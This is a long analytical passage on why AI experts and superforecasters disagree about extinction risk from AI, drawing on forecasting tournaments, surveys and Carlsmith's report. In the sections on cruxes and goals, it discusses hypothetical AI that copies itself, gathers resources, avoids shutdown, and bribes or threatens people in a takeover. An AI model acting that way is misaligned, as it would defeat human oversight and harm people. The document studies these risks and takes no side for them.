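The two sides' summaries of each other's views did not fully match the views themselves. The skeptics had two more arguments: that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous, and that there is little reason to expect an AI to want to harm large numbers of people. Neither has its own heading in the grouped list of the concerned participants' summaries, although a few individuals did mention delays in getting AI into use. These arguments matter because Rosenberg and colleagues later name timing and dangerous goals as the main themes in the long-term disagreement. The skeptics often described the concerned view as a case for caution about unlikely disasters, but most of the concerned participants did not think the disaster was unlikely.

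Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics, and three were not. Some people on both sides still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

In their results, Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against poor engagement, but in their conclusion they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" fits better. The study makes it unlikely that the groups disagreed because they had never heard each other's arguments. But a person can repeat an argument accurately without having worked through it, and the researchers themselves compared the lists to judge whether they matched.

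### What would change their minds by 2030

The groups might also have disagreed about the distant future because they had different expectations for the next few years. If so, they should largely agree about the risk when told to assume the same near-term event. Participants were therefore asked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change a person's forecast for 2100.

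Participants and organizers proposed about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions for "flash" forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions, one of which ran to 2070. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The organizers worked out how high each person would put the risk if it did not happen.

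They could do this because a person's present forecast has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is. One example in the report is an expert who puts the risk at 25%, gives a crux a 20% chance of happening, and would drop to 6.2% if it did. If x is the forecast when the event does not happen, then

0.25 = 0.20 × 0.062 + 0.80 × x

and x is 29.7%. The expert has one chance in five of falling by 18.8 points and four chances in five of rising by 4.7. These possible changes cancel out on average. A consistent forecaster can expect to change their mind but cannot expect to change it in a particular direction.

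*Value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer to such a question. The values in the report match the expected fall in *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. The expert's 25% forecast has an entropy of 0.2442, using base-10 logarithms. There is a 20% chance that the forecast would move to 6.2%, where entropy is 0.1009, and an 80% chance that it would move to 29.7%, where entropy is 0.2642. The expert therefore expects an average entropy of 0.2315, which is 0.0127, or about 5%, below the original. Learning whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe would reduce entropy to zero.

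The question set contained at least one crux about this informative for half of the concerned participants. For half of the skeptics, the best crux was at least 9.5% as informative as the oracle. But a skeptic at 0.1% starts with only about a seventieth as much uncertainty as an expert at 25%, so 9.5% of that uncertainty is very little. Such a skeptic also can't give more than a 10% chance that their forecast will ever rise above 1%, because a higher chance would put their present forecast above 0.1%.

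The two groups were interested in different events, as these medians from Rosenberg and colleagues show. "Risk" is the forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk | Skeptical: chance of event | Skeptical: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
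| Most people who have studied alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI kills people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

The concerned group would learn most from progress on alignment or the lack of it. The skeptics put more weight on harmful behavior in the real world and on new technologies that could kill everyone. Each group would also learn a good deal if people it already trusted changed their minds.

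The median participant in each group would not change their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4%, if the government required tests of AI systems before release, or if AI wrote successful apps and published review articles. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and danger. Others pointed out that the United States had grown that fast in some earlier periods without AI.

The two groups had different expectations for 2030, but these do not account for most of the disagreement. Even when both groups assumed that evaluators had found the dangerous abilities, their median forecasts were far apart, at 25% and 1% (top row of the table). Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one near-term question could explain about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. They did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, so a combination might explain more.

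The individual answers are also unstable. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI killed growing numbers of people in two events. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median fell to 17%, below the group's starting estimate. One expert's longer forecast was 90% and another's was 6%. Forecasters rarely find out whether conditional forecasts like these were good. The study also dropped 13 answers because they contradicted the same person's other answers.

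### The dangerous-capability crux

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. *Value of discrimination* measures how much they should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. It is negative if they should expect the disagreement to grow.

In an example of a nearly perfect shared crux, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. Alice thinks the growth has a 1% chance of happening, and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. All their disagreement is about whether the growth will happen, so they will agree by 2030, when they know whether it did.

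No question in the study came near this. The best one was whether ARC Evals (now METR), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being switched off when operating outside the laboratory. The study had 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants, which made 121 possible pairs with one person from each side. This question was the best shared crux for 49 of those pairs, counting both its ten-minute and its one-hour versions.

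Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair whose result was the median, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

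Predicting the gap requires a single probability that evaluators will find the abilities. The geometric mean of the two people's odds gives 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is only one point less than today's gap, a reduction of about 4.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

The reduction is small partly because this pair would disagree more if evaluators found the abilities. Yael's estimate would rise by about eight points, and Blake's would hardly move. Their estimates would move closer only if 2030 passed without such a finding, and then only because Yael had become somewhat less worried.

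Blake's indifference was unusual, however. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. In log odds, that move would close about 40% of the gap between the groups' starting medians if the concerned group's median stayed at 25%. A negative finding would close about 2%. These medians come from different people and don't describe any individual. Still, they suggest that the skeptics could move a long way if they saw dangerous abilities for themselves, although they did not expect to see them by 2030.

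The pairs also varied widely around this average. The question would be expected to remove 23% of the disagreement between one pair, aliased Flint and Riley, but to increase it for some others. One reason is that the experts interpreted a positive finding differently. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, others thought it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time, and a few expected these effects to cancel out.

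The wording is also loose enough that two people could see the same test result in 2030 and disagree about what it meant. One skeptic observed that a model might have all three abilities only weakly, and that having an ability does not mean using it to harm anyone. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected to one of the detailed criteria, apparently for this question. The reader thought it was much harder than the others for leading models that need specialized hardware, and would take a team of human engineers.

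There is reason to doubt that any question, even a better one, could close most of the gap by 2030. Suppose both groups would put the risk at 90% if some event happened and at 0.05% if it did not. The experts' present forecast of 25% would then imply that they give the event about a 28% chance, and the skeptics' forecast of 0.1% would imply a chance of about one in 1,800. The question would have to be about an event that the experts thought fairly likely within seven years and the skeptics thought almost impossible.

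### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer on the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median forecasts that at least one would happen were:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
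| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in those 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The experts expected the danger to come this century or probably not at all, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period, with more of it after 2200 than before. The skeptics gave AI nearly a one-in-three chance of doing humanity enormous harm, so "skeptical" is a misleading name for them. Several of them considered even their estimates for this century worryingly high, and one remarked that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

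The agreement is weaker than the 40% and 30% totals suggest, because the question covers very different disasters. The concerned group's median was 12% for an AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to people misusing AI so badly that well-being collapses. The two groups could give similar totals while fearing different things. Nobody has shown an ability to forecast over 1,000 years, so the similar totals are better evidence about how the participants think than about the future.

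Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

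The skeptics explained the gap of four centuries by pointing to obstacles that might keep a capable system from becoming a powerful one. The last few percent of tasks could be the hardest, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots have lagged behind software, and an AI without control of physical resources might have little power. Companies might run short of useful training data. People might also decide not to use the technology widely. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

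The concerned group thought several of these obstacles would matter less once AI could do research. A human-level system would work faster and more cheaply than people and would help build its successor, so superhuman AI could come soon after useful AI. It would not need robots if it could bribe, threaten or hire people, or act through computer networks.

This dispute is largely about how quickly new AI abilities lead to real power. Most new technologies have taken longer to spread than their promoters expected, which supports the skeptics' view. The concerned participants could reply that no earlier technology had helped to invent its own next version.

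The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics argued that the range of possible goals is huge and that only a few would give an AI any reason to kill everyone. They said an AI might be indifferent to people, and might prefer to avoid deception and violence because of their drawbacks. Some skeptics expected AI systems to pick up human values because developers train them on human writing.

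The concerned group relied on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. By this reasoning, an AI might destroy people without hating them, either to get the land and energy they use or to remove a threat. A system that behaved well in training might also have learned something other than what its developers intended, and the difference might show only in a new situation.

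The skeptics accepted that this could happen but saw no evidence that it was likely. Their point about the range of goals does not fully answer the argument that many different goals lead to the same behavior. But the argument doesn't establish how strong that tendency is, and a mild tendency to gather resources falls far short of killing every human being. Even on the question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, where survivors in remote places no longer affected the answer, the medians were 32% and 1%.

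Economic growth shows how hard it was to turn these differences into a forecast. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median skeptic gave 2%, and the highest skeptical forecast was below the lowest concerned one. Yet of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI. Others reasoned that if people were getting so much useful work out of AI, they must have learned to control it.

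### Distrust of long arguments

Many of these disputes stemmed from a disagreement about what counts as good evidence. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within a century. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to assume that people will do well alongside something far more intelligent than they are, given how many large mammals disappeared after humans reached their continents.

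The skeptics particularly distrusted arguments with many steps, because each step can look convincing even when the whole argument is unlikely, and because theories usually leave something out. They mentioned the Y2K computer scare, in which little of the predicted disaster happened. Three skeptics named the number of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other group.

A concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, said the two sides reason from opposite defaults. Skeptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people list what must go right for humanity to survive. A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. If extinction requires five things, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires five things, each with a 95% chance, all five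 happen with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a risk of 23%. These results are close to the two groups' medians.

Neither way of counting is correct by itself. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction understates the risk if one step makes the next more likely and the calculation treats them as independent. An AI capable enough to escape human control, for example, would probably also be better at acquiring resources. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to survival overstates the risk if people can recover from a failure at one of them. One skeptic argued along these lines that AI experts underrate safeguards that are very good but not perfect. The concerned group denied that its argument was especially long. In one participant's version, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they do not know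 how to control what it would want.

The forecasts about solving the alignment problem fit this account of the disagreement. Both groups gave a 5% chance of a theoretical solution by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. But the concerned group would choose the panel that decided whether the solution counted, so the skeptics may have doubted the panel's judgment as well as the value of a theoretical solution.

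Rosenberg and colleagues tested a clash of worldviews less directly than any other explanation. They inferred it mainly from what participants wrote and said, after the other explanations had left most of the gap unexplained. They did not measure worldviews separately or check whether the same people disagreed in the same way about subjects other than AI. They suggest that future work do both, and also test whether people who trust theoretical arguments are better or worse forecasters than people who don't.

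## Do experts discount the forecasters for lacking technical knowledge of AI?

Some of the people most worried about AI give little weight to the superforecasters' low estimates because they think these forecasters did not understand the technology. Accounts from the 2022 tournament support part of this complaint, but they suggest that many of the experts knew little about machine learning either. Later survey evidence links concern about AI to knowledge of the safety literature but not of machine learning. When superforecasters reviewed one expert's argument step by step, they were more pessimistic than he was about the most technical steps.

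### The complaint about the forecasters

Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), his account of taking part, that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. He understood their suspicion, since anyone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with powerful AI always about 30 years away. Skeptics also remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than people had predicted.

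McCluskey thought he had been poorly prepared himself. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where concern about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think advances in AI were hype. He had the impression that the most general AI systems matched about 10% of human thinking in 2022, up from under 1% a decade earlier, but he could not support this with solid evidence. The forecasters may therefore have failed to absorb a technical case that nobody had given them in a form they could check.

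An expert who commented on McCluskey's account remembered having more success, persuading "quite a few people" to raise their estimates, partly by mentioning considerations that were new to them and partly by correcting misreadings of the questions. If so, some participants had been giving low estimates without knowing the relevant arguments. The commenter conceded that the overall change was small.

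In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander wrote that he was unimpressed by the skeptics' objections about hype and causality, and that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion that also had to cover a dozen other questions was too little even for a smart person. He added that some of the "AI experts" might also have been new to the arguments if, for instance, they built robot arms.

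McCluskey's experience supports that last suspicion. He saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, but he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. The experts seemed to him more competent than pundits or politicians, but perhaps not by much. He wondered whether most of the changes of mind had been "the blind leading the blind". He gave more weight to the increased worry of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, after the tournament.

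Some of the technical questions received answers from hardly any specialists. According to McCluskey, 33 superforecasters, two AI specialists and five other experts answered the question about the most computing used in an AI experiment. One biology specialist later admitted following everyone else's predictions on AI because they had little to contribute. Some of the "experts" in a team discussion of AI were therefore no better informed than the superforecasters, though such answers do not affect the AI specialists' medians.

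Forecasters have also described the limits of their own methods. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), forecasts have often been more meaningful when forecasters studied a topic in depth and put their predictions in a report, but they don't often do this. One of the forecasters, Misha Yagudin, knew of at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI". A generalist who reads quickly across many subjects could easily combine two estimates that rely on different definitions.

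### The reply that extinction is not only a technical question

Defenders of the superforecasters answer that building a dangerous AI is only one part of the forecast. To kill nearly everyone, the AI would also have to win a struggle against people. How likely that is depends on armies, governments, supply chains and weapons, and someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of these. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said he would take an AI developer's predictions about AI development seriously, but would not accept the same person's word that an AI could build nanomachines and take over the planet within a month.

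Much of the argument in the tournament's team rationales was not about the technical details of AI. One team said that a hostile AI would need to control mines, chip supplies and robot factories, and that several nuclear-armed countries would try to stop it. Another pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that isolated peoples number around ten thousand, twice the population at which the question counted humanity as extinct. Teams also disagreed about whether people would hand control of critical systems to AI and whether regulation would work. Other teams made technical points, such as that larger models might not lead to AGI without a new breakthrough.

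Superforecasters have done well on questions about conflict, even compared with intelligence analysts who had relevant expertise. But another reader argued that this success may not carry over to AI. Most people have followed world politics all their lives, and past wars and crises give forecasters a base rate to start from. In 2022, people had neither that familiarity with AI nor a comparable record to draw on. The forecasters' advantage in judging conflicts also matters less the more capable one expects the AI to be, because their experience is of struggles between humans and may be a poor guide to an opponent that can out-plan every government.

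The defenders also point out that the superforecasters had read the experts' reasons. Mixed teams discussed the same arguments for weeks, and in the 2023 study each side could summarize most of the other's case. The superforecasters were also aware of the trend in AI performance. In a passage Alexander quotes, the organizers say the groups hardly differed on how well AI would do on three standard tests by 2030. McCluskey concluded that much of the disagreement was about whether such results show general intelligence or only skill at narrow tasks, a question that knowing the results does not settle.

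Some superforecasters discounted the experts. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism" about progress, and that readers should be skeptical of their predictions. Another cited a "lack of real experts" as a reason to give less weight to people who expected AGI soon.

The experts made their largest known concession to the superforecasters on a technical question, the cost of the biggest AI training run. According to McCluskey, the domain experts' forecast for 2030 fell from $10 billion to $180 million, while his own was $12 billion. If the experts had ignored the superforecasters mainly for lacking technical knowledge, they should have conceded least on technical questions. But very few AI specialists answered this one, so the change is only weak evidence about how specialists treat generalists.

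### Trespassing by both groups

Each group accuses the other of what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, or judging matters outside one's field of expertise (Ballantyne, 2019, *Epistemic Trespassing*). *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty* quotes Ballantyne's view that trespassers lack either the relevant evidence or the skills to interpret it. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted the health benefits of vitamin C against the views of medical experts. When studies of high doses failed to find the benefits he claimed, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

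According to Watson (2022), Ballantyne holds that trespassing is usually, though not always, a bad way to form beliefs. Ballantyne also thinks that trespassing is very common now that so much research crosses fields, and that people should respond by being more modest.

The risk of extinction from AI spans several fields. Superforecasters are outside their expertise when they judge whether training could give a model dangerous goals, and so are machine-learning researchers when they judge whether governments could contain such a model. People who study AI risk full-time have thought about both questions, but they cannot show that they are good at predicting such catastrophes, because none has happened. Critics of Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C were in a much better position, since they could test those claims.

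Ballantyne distinguishes between evidence and skill, and each group can pick up the other's evidence more easily than its skill. A superforecaster can learn evidence about AI by reading what experts write, but it is harder to learn to tell a sound technical argument from a plausible one. An AI researcher can look up how often wars escalate or new technologies disappoint, but cannot quickly acquire a superforecaster's practice at turning such facts into probabilities. If both groups are trespassing, modesty gives the experts, as well as the forecasters, a reason to move toward the other group's view.

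### Does technical knowledge go with higher estimates?

Those who make this complaint assume that people become more worried as they learn more about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested something close to this among 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited from the research fellowship that funded the survey.

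Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. Many knew little about the safety ideas. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) For *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, the figures were 23% and 58%.

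People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in belief.

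The most concerned respondents, however, knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did. Safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. All nine averages that Field gives for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

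Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The survey cannot establish that, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, and people who find its premises implausible may stop early. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the risk, and another was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Beliefs moved slightly toward concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This experiment was the only part of the survey that could have shown cause and effect, but five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds.

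*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied people who heard the arguments at greater length. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

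Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the change depended on how much people already knew about the arguments:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
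| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for experts is based on two people, both of whom lowered their estimates. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, both would have lowered it one time in four. The study suggests that experts may have been better able to follow Kestin's objections, but two people are too few to show this.

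Before the event, people gave similar estimates whether they knew the arguments well or less well. This differs from the pattern in Field's survey, perhaps because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People who had heard the arguments and dismissed them probably did not attend. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors, although responses were anonymous.

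The talk's effect on newcomers supports part of the complaint about the forecasters. Someone who has never heard the case for concern may give a low estimate for that reason, and may raise it within an hour or so. But the talk had much less effect on people who already knew the case. The skeptics of 2023 knew it by the end of their study, so something else must explain their low estimates.

Field's survey and the Harvard survey both asked people to rate their own familiarity, so neither shows who understood the arguments best. The larger AI Impacts surveys support Field's result on machine learning, since their respondents gave far lower estimates than people who work on AI safety. So although the superforecasters lacked training in machine learning, these surveys give little reason to assume that it would have raised their estimates.

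### How people weigh advice in experiments

Experts might discount the superforecasters even without a special reason, because people discount most advice. Psychologists study this with *judge-adviser* experiments, in which a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The researchers then calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far the judge moved toward the adviser's estimate.

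In experiments that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, judges answered factual questions, such as when a historical event took place, and received advice on them. They gave more weight to their own first answers than to the advice, which made their final answers less accurate than they could have been. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Judges also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. In such studies, people typically give advice a weight of around 0.3, and a 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues put the average at about 0.4.

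How much weight people give advice depends on who gives it and how surprising it is. In their 2006 review, Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal reported that people relied more on advisers who seemed expert or confident. Yaniv found in experiments that people who knew more about the subject changed their answers less in response to advice, and that advice far from a person's own answer received less weight. Thomas Schultze and colleagues reported in 2015 that people also gave little weight to advice very close to their own answers, though such advice made them more confident.

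Given these findings, we would expect the AI experts to change their estimates only a little. They knew more about AI than the superforecasters, or thought they did, and the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was about an eighth of theirs. If an expert at 3% gave an estimate of 0.38% the usual laboratory weight of 0.3, the expert would end at about 2.2%, or 1.6% if the weight is applied in log odds. In the 2023 study, the concerned group gave less weight than this, at 0.20 in probability and 0.05 in log odds.

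Alexander moved further than that group did. After reading the tournament's results, he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. If we treat the superforecasters' 0.38% as advice, he gave it a weight of 0.25 to 0.40 measured in probability, but only 0.08 to 0.14 in log odds. He felt tempted to move when he thought of experts and forecasters in the abstract, but much less so when he read McCluskey's description of their arguments. Seeing the reasons made him discount the advice, whereas in laboratory studies people are supposed to discount advice because the adviser's reasons are hidden from them.

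The laboratory figures are only a rough guide to the AI dispute. A judge who guesses the date of a treaty has usually spent a few seconds on it, has no public position to defend, and receives a single number as advice. An AI expert may have worked on the question of AI risk for years and may have read the superforecasters' reasons as well as their estimates. Researchers can also check the treaty's date and show that the judge should have moved further toward the advice, but nobody can yet do this for extinction. A low weight of advice therefore does not by itself show that the experts made a mistake.

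Researchers could test the complaint directly with a variation on these experiments. They could show AI experts a low estimate with a written argument, telling half of them that it came from a superforecaster and the other half that it came from a machine-learning researcher. If the second group lowered their own estimates more, the experts would be discounting forecasters for their presumed lack of technical knowledge. Without such a test, the evidence on experts' motives comes from what individuals have said.

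### Joseph Carlsmith's reply to the superforecasters

The clearest individual account comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. In a 2021 report, he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, later asked superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities for the premises, with funding from Open Philanthropy.

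Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compares the superforecasters' combined figures from May 2023 with his own:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build capable, planning AI systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
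| Some deployed systems seek power and do damage on the scale of $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| Their power-seeking ends in the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. The last three multiply to 0.5% on theirs and 25% on his, a difference of about fifty times. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that companies would have good reason to deploy systems that were very hard to make safe, but far less likely that such systems would do enormous damage and take control.

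The comparison shows where the disagreement lay, but it is a less reliable guide to how large it was. The superforecasters' figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while they gave 1% for all six together. This can happen because combining a group's answers to each premise and then multiplying gives a different result from combining each person's overall probability. Splitting an event into many steps can also make the overall probability too low, an error that critics call the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Good Judgment's survey included a question about this error.

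These figures don't fit well with the idea that the superforecasters were less worried because they had missed the technical case. They were more pessimistic than the expert about how hard it is to make AI safe. A critic could still argue that anyone who gives disempowerment a 5% chance has not grasped what a system much more intelligent than people could do. That objection is narrower, and it concerns a system that nobody has studied. The sixth premise is partly about what would make a future without human control bad, and knowledge of machine learning does not answer that question.

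Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that he had moved "somewhat" but not heavily toward the superforecasters' estimates, and he gave no new figure. His main reason was that the written arguments he had read had not changed his mind much. He was also unsure how far to defer to the superforecasters' numbers without arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less established. He did not say that they lacked technical knowledge.

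His other reason was that he had already allowed for some disagreement, because he knew when he wrote his report that many thoughtful people who had considered the risk put it lower than he did. Someone who has made that allowance should adjust again only if a new group is better informed than expected or gives an estimate further from their own than expected. Nobody else can check how large his adjustment was. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report, says that he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% a year after writing the report. His comparison still used the original 5%, but the superforecasters' 1% was less than a tenth of his more recent estimate.

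The superforecasters gave higher estimates of risk over a longer period. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith compared himself to the tournament's experts, who had also kept disagreeing after hearing the other side, and said he wanted to think more about how to respond to such disagreement.

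## Did rewards, reputation or group loyalty keep experts from moving?

The rewards in the 2022 tournament gave experts little reason to lower their estimates of AI risk, but they probably don't explain why so few did. Participants could earn money by predicting what others would say or by persuading them, without changing their own minds. In the 2023 study, where participants were paid by the hour, estimates hardly moved either. Claims about reputation and group loyalty are harder to assess, because most come from comments by participants and onlookers. The best statistical evidence is a pattern in the forecasts of the people most worried about AI, which could reflect bias or simply follow from their theory.

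### Why a correct forecast of extinction can't earn a prize

A prize for accurately forecasting the risk of human extinction could be paid only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, and the prize is $1,000 times one minus the squared error. If the organizers could pay whatever happened, a forecaster who reported a probability p would expect to earn

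1,000 × [0.9 × (1 − p²) + 0.1 × (1 − (1 − p)²)]

The expected prize is highest when the forecaster reports their true estimate of the probability of extinction, p, which is 10%. But the organizers can't pay after an extinction, so the part of the expected prize that depends on that outcome disappears. The remainder, $900 × (1 − p²), is highest when the forecaster reports zero risk, although reporting 10% lowers the expected winnings by only $9.

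If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, there would still be people to award the prize, but few participants will be alive in 2100 to receive it. Humanity's survival would also be only weak evidence about which group had been right, because survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' median extinction risk of 0.38% as under the experts' median of 3%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance in choosing forecasting questions. Organizers can score a question about next year soon, but it may have little to do with human extinction, and the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve. The paper proposes combining accuracy scores with "intersubjective" scores, which measure how well people predict one another's judgments.

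### What the tournament paid for

The organizers promised recruits between $2,000 and $10,000 each, depending on how much they took part and how accurate they were, and asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Someone who worked the minimum hours for 16 weeks and received the lowest amount would have earned about $42 an hour. The organizers also offered $2,000 each to ten people who completed the application survey, with better odds for those who answered its forecasting questions more accurately.

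The tournament rewarded accuracy on nearer-term questions, but even there feedback was slow. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 out of 172 questions, presumably counting each date as a separate question. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also offered bonuses for explanations that persuaded others, if the writer had also forecast accurately.

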